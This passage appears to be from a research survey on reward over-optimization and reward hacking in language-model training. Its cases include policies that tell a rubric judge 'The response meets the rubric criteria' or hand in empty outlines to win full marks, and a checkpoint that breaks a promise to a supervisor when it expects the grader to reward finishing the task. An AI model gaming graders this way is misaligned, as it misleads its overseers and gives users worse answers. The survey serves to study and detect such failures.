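To measure when training starts to do harm, researchers need to compare the proxy reward with a more trusted score. Human ratings would be expensive to collect throughout a training run, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the large model's score as the reference reward.

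The reference reward typically rose and then fell while the proxy reward continued to rise. Writing D for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-n: reference reward = D × (a − b × D)

reinforcement learning: reference reward = D × (a − b × ln D)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.2, the best-of-n curve would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25 and return to its starting level at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

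Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the reference reward as stopping training early, so it offered no better trade-off between quality and distance from the original model. The researchers cautioned that this finding could depend on their settings.

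They also warned that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed in the ways that matter. A small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially. Raising a word from 0.1% to 10.9% of answers, with no other change, adds only about 0.41 units of KL divergence, compared with up to 3.17 for choosing the best of 64 answers. A word can therefore become conspicuous while the total KL divergence is still small.

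#### Later results

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, but later work found similar curves with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods well when GPT-4's judgments served as the reference, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. Word choice is also a simple feature, but these results don't establish that models treat it as they treat length.

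Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved a limit on the improvement in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2qM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and q is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise the limit, and the policy may over-optimize.

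The budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so adding data helps slowly. If q is 1%, then 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6, and a million support about 9.9. Ten times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 14%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

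More data can correct mistakes caused by too few comparisons, but not a preference that the raters share. In this research, the reference model also supplies the labels, so whatever it prefers counts as quality. If it favored "nuanced," a policy that learned to overuse the word would appear to have improved. These curves can therefore miss habits that raters or judges pass on.

#### Rare but enormous errors

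The harm from optimizing a measure also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. Optimizing the measure does little harm if the errors follow a normal distribution. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

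A KL penalty may not help when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that the error in an answer's score exceeds x is 1/x². If the policy moves 1% of its probability to answers with errors above 1,000, its average score rises by about 20 points for a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead moves 0.1% to answers with errors above a million, the score rises by about 2,000 points for a KL divergence of only 0.02. None of the gain has to come from better answers. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 could add at most 0.2 points. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso made this argument in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) and concluded that KL regularization doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors.

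A bonus for using a word once can't cause this kind of failure by itself, because its size is fixed. A grader that adds points for every repetition is more dangerous, since the bonus can grow without limit as the answer gets longer.

### When a common word does real harm

A word can reach its plateau without making any individual answer noticeably worse. If the bonus is 0.096 and applies only once per answer, the word adds at most 0.096 points to the average score. If the proxy reward rises by one point during the same run, more than 90% of the increase must come from other changes, which may well be improvements.

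The harm is clearer when a favored word replaces something useful. A model may call an issue "nuanced" and leave out the complication the reader needs to know about. Repeating favored words can also take up space or make a sentence harder to follow. In those cases, a good reference grader should score the answer lower than a version without those words.

Some harm appears only across many answers, each of which might be fine on its own. If a word appears in 0.1% of answers, someone who reads 50 answers a week would expect to see it about once every 20 weeks. At 0.68%, they would expect to see it about once every three weeks, and at 10.9%, in more than five answers every week.

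The reference reward can fall for reasons other than the word. For example, the policy may have started making more factual errors at the same time. Researchers can check by having the reference grader score counterfactual pairs made from the finished answers. If removing the word doesn't raise the scores, the decline came from something else, and suppressing the word would only hide a sign that training had gone too far.

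## Training runs against judges with known or suspected preferences

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly how much a judge favors a word, or whether the model's answers would have changed the same way without that preference. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a preference of their own to a judge and training a model against it.

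### A preference planted on purpose

Their test environment, CHERRL, combines the verdicts of two judges:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The first judge marks an answer against a rubric and gives it a clean score from 0 to 1. The second checks only for the planted feature, and the bonus is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. Both judges are copies of Qwen3.5-27B. Because the researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately, they can tell whether a rising training score comes from better answers or from the bonus.

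Each run used a judge with a planted preference for one of four features: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a three-part format. On VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks, the favored words were "empower" and related words. On HealthBench, the judge favored a closing phrase like "feel free to ask". The runs trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO.

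The clean judge also makes errors. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095. A natural word preference worth 0.05 points could easily go unnoticed among errors of that size, but the planted bonus can be identified because the logs show which answers received it.

#### When exploitation begins

To date the start of the hacking, Wang and colleagues look for the first training step at which two conditions hold:

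1. The average gap between the training score and the clean score reaches a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
2. The share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature, according to a simple text-matching program, reaches 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%.

They smooth both measures over five steps and try all 12 combinations of thresholds. The onset is the step that the combinations produce most often, and the range of all 12 results shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Since the gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, the first condition requires 16% to 24% of answers to earn it.

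Six of the eight runs met both conditions:

| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

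The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers early in training. The other two runs, with a warm tone planted on VerInstruct and a format planted on HealthBench, showed no hacking before training ended.

An onset marks when the feature became common, not when the answers began to suffer, because the rule doesn't check whether the clean score has stopped rising. An onset also doesn't mark the feature's first appearance. The policy already used the "feel free" closing before training made it routine. When the researchers labeled answers without knowing which step they came from, they found at least a weak form of the closing in every high-scoring HealthBench answer they sampled from before the onset.

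#### What the bonus cost

Wang and colleagues then tested the finished models on benchmarks. IFBench measures how precisely a model follows instructions, so it is the closest match to the VerInstruct training.

| Model | IFBench, after VerInstruct training | HealthBench, after HealthBench training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted feature | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
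| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Tone | no hacking | 43.2 |

The word bonus did different amounts of damage on the two datasets. On IFBench, the model trained with the bonus ended up worse than it started, which is reward hacking even by the stricter definition that compares a model with its starting point. On HealthBench, the model trained with the bonus improved by 1.6 points, about a third of the 4.6 points that clean training added. This doesn't count as reward hacking by the stricter definition, although a better grader would have produced a better model.

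These results come from single runs. Clean training on VerInstruct also lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, from 10.3 to 8.5, while the model trained with the word bonus scored 9.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some hacked answers misled the benchmark's judge.

The training runs don't show why a bonus for "empower" made the model worse at following instructions. The word may have displaced useful content. AI systems that examined the training logs described the answers as stuffed with the word, and such repetition makes it hard to follow instructions that limit length or vocabulary.

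The bonus may also have outweighed the rest of the score. Suppose the clean scores in a group of rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.15, and half the rollouts contain "empower." The bonus then has a standard deviation of 0.25, so it accounts for nearly three quarters of the reward variance that GRPO learns from. The policy mostly learns to write "empower" until almost every answer contains the word.

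#### Why some features catch on sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the timing with two factors. One is how often the feature already accompanies good answers, which they measure over the first 60 steps. They count an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among good answers / odds of the feature among the others

If 20% of good answers and 10% of the others contain a word, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio near 1 means the feature is about equally common in both groups. For self-praise the ratio was close to one half, so answers with self-praise tended to have lower clean scores, which would have offset part of the bonus.

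Within each dataset, the features with higher odds ratios took hold sooner, as this explanation predicts. Three features can be ordered in six ways, so two perfect matches would happen by chance about once in 36 tries.

Wang and colleagues write that the relationship also held when they changed the size of the bonus, but their figures don't support this. With a bonus of 0.3, the format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the closing phrase on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same happened with a bonus of 1.0. This may be because the two features belong to different datasets, but the sweep included no other features.

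An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. A word in one answer out of a thousand can have the same ratio as a word in half of them, but it will spread more slowly. The researchers suggest that two runs showed no hacking because of rarity, since few answers to an instruction-following task end with a blessing. Starting frequency is probably a third factor.

The remaining factor is how easy the feature is to produce. When asked directly for each feature 300 times, Qwen3-4B produced the words every time, the tone 98.7% of the time, self-praise 95% and the format only 66%. This matches how fast each feature grew once it was established. The closing phrase went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps, while the format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

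This is the paper's least encouraging result for word preferences. A policy may need a long time to learn a difficult structure, even if the reward is large, but almost any model can already produce favored words such as "empower" without further training.

#### Is the bonus realistic?

CHERRL's bonus of 0.5 for writing "empower" is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts in the *Autorubric* training run had an average of 7.44 criteria, so each would be worth about 0.13 points if they all counted equally. The bonus therefore adds as much to the score as meeting nearly four such criteria.

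Wang and colleagues repeated the HealthBench word run with other bonuses and recorded when the closing phrase reached a given share of answers:

| Bonus | 20% of answers | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | step 139 | step 151 | step 168 |
| 0.5 | step 93 | step 103 | step 111 |
| 1.0 | step 80 | step 91 | step 100 |

Doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the time needed by only 13 steps, probably because a larger bonus hardly changes GRPO's advantages once it accounts for most of the spread in scores. Cutting the bonus to 0.3 added 46 steps. If the time needed keeps growing in inverse proportion to the bonus, a preference worth 0.05 points would take around 830 steps to reach 20% of answers. The VerInstruct word run ended at step 631, so a developer running a similar schedule might stop training before then.

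That is a rough extrapolation from a few runs of one small model. Natural preferences also differ in kind from the planted one. The second judge in CHERRL checks every answer for the same feature, whereas a real judge's preference may vary from task to task. The experiments show that a word bonus can take over a training run and lower the quality of the result, but not how small a bonus can do so.

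### Weak and strong judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used judges with no deliberately planted preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided reference judgments. On answers Qwen gave before this training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

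Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked which criteria the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. They then asked how much of this new credit was undeserved:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. The rate is a cautious estimate because it counts a criterion as rejected only when every panel member rejects it.

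| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training against the weak judge, roughly two thirds of the new credit in medicine was for things the answers didn't contain. The rise was almost the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The rate can rise because real improvement slows, even if the policy gets no better at fooling the judge. Suppose that between two checkpoints the judge gives 60 points of deserved credit and 40 points of mistaken credit, for a rate of 40%. If deserved credit later falls to 20 points while mistaken credit stays at 40, the rate climbs to 67%.

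Other results suggest that the mistakes accumulated and did harm. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end.

#### Where the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched the text to the criterion too loosely, most often by accepting an answer on the right topic that didn't include the required claim.

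Vocabulary probably matters most when the judge matches responses to criteria loosely. If a criterion asks for an explanation of how a drug affects the kidneys, a judge that checks only the topic may pass a response that just contains the word "nephrotoxicity." The policy would then learn to include the term and skip the explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't count words, so we can't tell from their data how often this happened.

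The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

#### Why a strong judge doesn't rescue an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained against the strong judge with answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

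The panel also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the changes from the original model to the trained one:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model's answers covered more but were worse in every other way. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding a fault or on checking that a statement was true. Listing what a good answer should mention is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way an answer might be bloated, misleading or irrelevant.

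During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change adds about 13 points out of 100 to the rubric score and the second subtracts about 0.2, so the policy could neglect faults almost entirely with little effect on its score.

Overused words can go unpenalized for the same reason. Unless a criterion says an answer should avoid stock phrases, a judge that follows the rubric has no basis for taking off points for the fifth "nuanced." If the word helps satisfy a criterion about acknowledging complexity, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will reward it.

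Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the evidence for this explanation is correlational, because they didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The panel that judged without a rubric was also made up of models, which may dislike long answers more than patients would. Still, the drop in factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the loss in overall quality by more than half in both subjects, so a better judge helps even when the rubric is incomplete.

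### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

The most direct way to exploit a judge with words is to tell it that the answer is good. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) came across this at Meta while studying how best to prepare a model for training against rubrics. Their paper, *OPD Before RL*, compares two kinds of preparation on RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions.

In the first method, a larger teacher model saw the rubric and wrote complete answers, and the student learned to imitate them through SFT. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers without seeing the rubric. The teacher saw the rubric and gave probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer, and the student learned to match them. Both students then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

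After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, many answers from the SFT student described themselves instead of doing the task. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The student wrote that its answer derived the result, was at least 7,000 words long and was factual, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it a perfect score of 1.000. The other student wrote out formulas for the same prompt and got 0.648.

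The researchers searched 4,096 of the SFT student's answers for such claims and found them in 3,082, or 75.2%. They had the same judge regrade those answers, telling it to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score for all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42, and then to 0.40 after a check that the quotations contained real content. Because the other quarter kept their old scores, the regraded answers must have lost about 0.54 points on average before that check.

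That is slightly more than the bonus in CHERRL. Some of it may not have been a reward for the claims, since the new instructions were stricter in general. But it suggests that a phrase can raise the scores given by a judge with no planted preference about as much as CHERRL's artificial bonus does. A claim of compliance is unusually powerful because, unlike an ordinary favored word, it can win credit on every criterion at once.

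Once the habit was established, the rubric score could do little to reverse it. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight of the SFT student's rollouts received full credit, so the score gave GRPO no training signal on those prompts. An honest answer to them could not have scored higher.

#### Where the phrases came from

Only 1.7% of the other student's answers contained such claims, although it trained against the same judge. A weakness in the judge was therefore not enough to produce the habit, since the student also had to write the phrase in the first place.

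Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the SFT examples supplied it. The teacher had instructions to maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its answers may have included assurances that they were complete and correct. The student would have copied these assurances, and the judge would then have reinforced them. In OpenAI's account of the goblins, the reward came first and the SFT examples came later.

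Changing the teacher's instructions removed this habit, but the student developed another. In a second run, the researchers asked the teacher simply to write a complete answer using the rubric. After reinforcement learning, the student began to produce outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote notes such as "Discuss the performance implications" but never discussed them, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such commands flagged 42.6% of answers. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

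The difference between the two students is less clear than the regraded scores suggest, because only answers flagged by the phrase search were regraded. The second student's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but with 1.7% of answers flagged, it could hardly have moved much, whatever the quality of the rest. The paper also includes a fairer test, in which GPT-4o-mini graded every answer in a held-out set and was instructed to ignore unsupported claims. The 7-billion-parameter students scored 0.815 after SFT and 0.829 after distillation. The difference is small, but Mahmoud and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini to be a weak judge, and it may have missed some of the empty answers.

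### A habit, or an attempt to please the grader?

When a policy writes that its answer meets the rubric, it may only have learned a phrase that happened to be rewarded. Or it may have learned to infer what a grader prefers and provide it, in which case it would switch to other phrases if it inferred that the grader preferred them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second tendency reward-seeking and introduces a test for it. The test uses three coding choices that do not affect whether a program works: building a Python list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or a longer for-loop, using single or double quotation marks, and handling errors in one of two styles.

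#### The grader gap

Højmark and colleagues test whether changing what a model believes about its grader also changes the code it writes. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat the belief as an established fact. Putting the belief in the prompt wouldn't work well, because the model might not believe it or might recognize a test.

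If a model is trained only on the claim that graders reward list comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be doing so because it inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model on opposite stories, one in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and one in which these preferences are reversed.

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them

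Suppose a model writes comprehensions 80% of the time in both copies. Its grader gap is zero, because this habit doesn't depend on what the model believes. If another model writes them 85% of the time in the first copy and 25% in the second, its gap is 60 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that the model follows users' preferences over the grader's. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues instead use the difference in log odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't fall or rise much further.

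The researchers first tried the method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and note that the original model already favored the grader.

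#### What the gap showed

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. So later checkpoints had become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other three main sets, and the researchers don't know why.

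The same method gave a more serious result when the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

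Reward hacking and reward-seeking don't always go together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, which can raise its score without any reasoning about how the score is produced. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack showed different degrees of reward-seeking in the test. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the hacking-trained version of GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 33 for the original. For the hacking-trained version of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

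#### What this implies for word habits

Most word habits are probably of the simpler kind, since they can arise from training updates alone. Such a habit should have a grader gap near zero and persist in everyday use, where nobody is scoring the answers.

A reward-seeking model could start using a word it had never been rewarded for because it had read that graders like that word. It could also avoid a favored word in evaluations that it believed penalized the word, but keep using it elsewhere. A developer who counted words only in formal tests would then underestimate how often the model uses the word.

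Højmark and colleagues didn't test words in ordinary prose, and o3's growing gap on code doesn't explain why any model overuses "nuanced." A model can also have both a habit that sets its usual rate for a word and beliefs about graders that shift that rate up or down. But researchers could easily adapt the method to words by training one copy of a model on documents in which graders like "nuanced" and readers are tired of it, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. Both copies would read the word about equally often, so exposure should affect them alike. If both then used "nuanced" at the same high rate, that would suggest a habit.

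## Finding the words a grader rewards

Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, knew to look for "empower" because they had planted the preference for it themselves. Developers who train against an ordinary judge don't know in advance which words it favors. What people can find depends on the data they have. Anyone can collect a model's answers, and many preference datasets are public, but usually only the developer has the training logs.

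### Comparing a model's words with people's

Earlier lists of AI-associated words depended partly on researchers' judgment about which words to keep. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, introduced two scores that a program can calculate for every word. They gave the first halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021 to the base and instruction-trained versions of six open models, from the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi families, and compared the continuations with the human-written second halves.

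Raw counts can mislead because one text may repeat a word many times, and a longer text gives every word more chances to appear. The program therefore takes a 50-word window from each text, at the same relative position in the human and model versions, and records only whether a word occurs there. It treats "delve" and "delved" as the same word. A word's prevalence is roughly the share of windows that contain it.

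The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) measures overuse:

LAS = prevalence in the model's text − prevalence in human text

If 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human windows contain a word, its LAS is 0.08. The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) estimates how much of the overuse arose after pretraining:

TPS = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose a word's prevalence is 0.10 in the human text (H), 0.12 in the base model's text (B) and 0.20 in the instruction-trained model's text (I). The instruction-trained model's prevalence is 0.10 higher than the human text's and 0.08 higher than the base model's. TPS is the smaller difference, 0.08, minus the 0.02 by which B exceeds H, which gives 0.06.

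This is a strict test, because the base model's overuse counts against a word twice. If the shares are 10%, 15% and 19%, later training raised the word's prevalence by four points, but its TPS is 0.04 − 0.05, or −0.01. A word can therefore have a low TPS even if later training made it more common.

These are average scores for some of the words that the six instruction-trained models overused:

| Word | LAS | TPS |
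|---|---|---|
| these | 0.162 | 0.112 |
| suggest | 0.093 | 0.052 or less |
| finding (noun) | 0.080 | 0.055 |
| furthermore | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| highlight (verb) | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| crucial | 0.053 | 0.052 |

Nearly all the overuse of "furthermore," "highlight" and "crucial" appeared after pretraining. But the base models already overused "suggest" slightly more than the instruction-trained ones did, with an average LAS of 0.096, so a grader is an unlikely cause of that word's overuse.

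The results barely changed with different random windows. The models also overused 240 of the 291 words on one earlier list of AI-associated vocabulary. That overlap is weaker evidence if the cutoff for overuse is low, since many ordinary words would have a slightly positive score by chance.

#### Rare words

Both scores subtract one share from another, so they give the most weight to common words. In Juzek and Ward's earlier experiment with Llama, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. At the higher rate, about 0.26% of 50-word windows would contain it, so the increase would add only about 0.0025 to its LAS, less than a sixtieth of the score for "these." Juzek and colleagues suggest that ratios might capture such words better, but ratios are unstable when a word occurs only once or twice in the comparison text.

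Another option is to pool many rare words. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, grouped nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs by origin. Most of the instruction-trained models used a larger share of words from French or Latin, such as "nuanced" and "enhance," than their base versions did. The researchers suggest this may be a shift toward prestigious language, since such words often sound formal in English. Llama's share of these words rose among nouns and among adverbs but fell overall, because nouns and adverbs made up less of its text.

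#### What the comparison can't separate

Despite its name, the Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) covers all training after the base model, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ming and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate instruction tuning from preference training. For example, SFT introduced "serendipity" into OLMo and later training made it less common, but a word like this could still have a positive TPS.

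Outsiders also can't calculate TPS for the models behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not released a base version of any main model since GPT-4. They can measure how often those models write "goblin," but they can't compare that with the rate before the later training.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Any measure of overuse depends on the text used for comparison. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation calls for. Frequency alone can't identify a tic, because technical writing has to repeat its terms and a worried user may need reassurance. The human text should therefore match the model's in genre and purpose, since an encyclopedia article, for example, would be a poor baseline for a support conversation.

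The topic of a text can make a model seem to favor a word. Juzek and Ward traced the rise of "radar" in Llama's output to several abstracts about radar. Its rate of 16.4 per million words amounts to more than 30 uses. If they all came from five abstracts, counting the word at most once per abstract would give a total of no more than five. It also helps to compare each continuation with the author's own second half, since an author who starts an abstract about radar will probably mention it again.

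"Frog" is harder, because the same word can be a metaphor in one answer and the subject of another. Wu and colleagues propose two rates for such cases:

incidence = answers that contain the expression / all answers

unwarranted incidence = answers with at least one unnecessary or inappropriate use / all answers

Suppose 50 of 10,000 answers mention frogs and 30 mention goblins. Annotators judge that two of the frog answers and 27 of the goblin answers did not need to mention the creature. "Frog" has the higher incidence, 0.50% compared with 0.30%, but its unwarranted incidence is only 0.02%, compared with 0.27% for "goblin." Someone has to read each use in context, so this measure is practical for a short list of suspected words but not for a whole vocabulary.

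People who study a commercial model from outside also need to record when they collected its answers, because a company can change a model without renaming it. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it under the same name with a version meant to repeat itself less. A sample collected across that whole week would mix answers from two models.

### Searching preference data without a word list

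Overuse in a model's answers doesn't show that a grader rewards the word, so researchers also search the preference data. Most start with a feature they already suspect, such as jargon or length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let a program find the features instead:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ.
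2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data into a few active components, learns 32 features of these differences. On average, about four are active for any pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its measured values better than chance.
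4. A regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, with a control for length.

The regression for each feature has this form:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win.

The first three steps show which preferences the data could reveal, without using the raters' choices. Raters can express a preference only about something that differs between the two answers. If both answers always contain "nuanced," the raters' choices can't show whether they like or dislike the word.

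The source of the answers therefore matters. In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with diverse values, which differed mostly in content. Raters who compare answers from many models may have more opportunity to reward a verbal habit.

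#### What the raters rewarded

Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
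| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |

Some preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, an older collection of conversations with an AI assistant. Developers often mix such datasets, so the combined data can both reward and penalize the same style.

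When the researchers read the examples behind the penalty for sustainability, they found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. That probably explains the penalty better than hostility to environmentalism does, since about three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these raters' choices could learn to penalize words about sustainability even when a user asks about the environment.

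The features predicted raters' choices with an accuracy of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766, so the features capture much of what a reward model can learn, but not all of it. Movva's team also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that prompts a language model to propose principles behind the raters' choices.

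With only 32 features per dataset, the method is too coarse to isolate most single words. A preference for "nuanced" would probably be part of a broader feature, such as a cautious tone. The features are also only correlated with ratings, so they don't establish what raters were responding to. Researchers could use a broad feature to find a suspicious group of answers, count the words in them, and then test the most likely words with counterfactual pairs.

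### Watching a training run

Training logs contain the model's rollouts and the scores they earned. OpenAI used such records to compare answers with and without creature words, but it already suspected "goblin" and "gremlin." Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, which doesn't need a suspected word to start from, and tested it on the CHERRL runs.

The agent is a language model with tools for reading logs and running calculations. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and overall scores, but not the separate clean score and bonus that would reveal the planted preference. It compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, and counts how often the shortcut appears. It then checks training steps in between to narrow down when the shortcut became common. If the evidence doesn't support any explanation, the agent should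 stop without raising an alarm.

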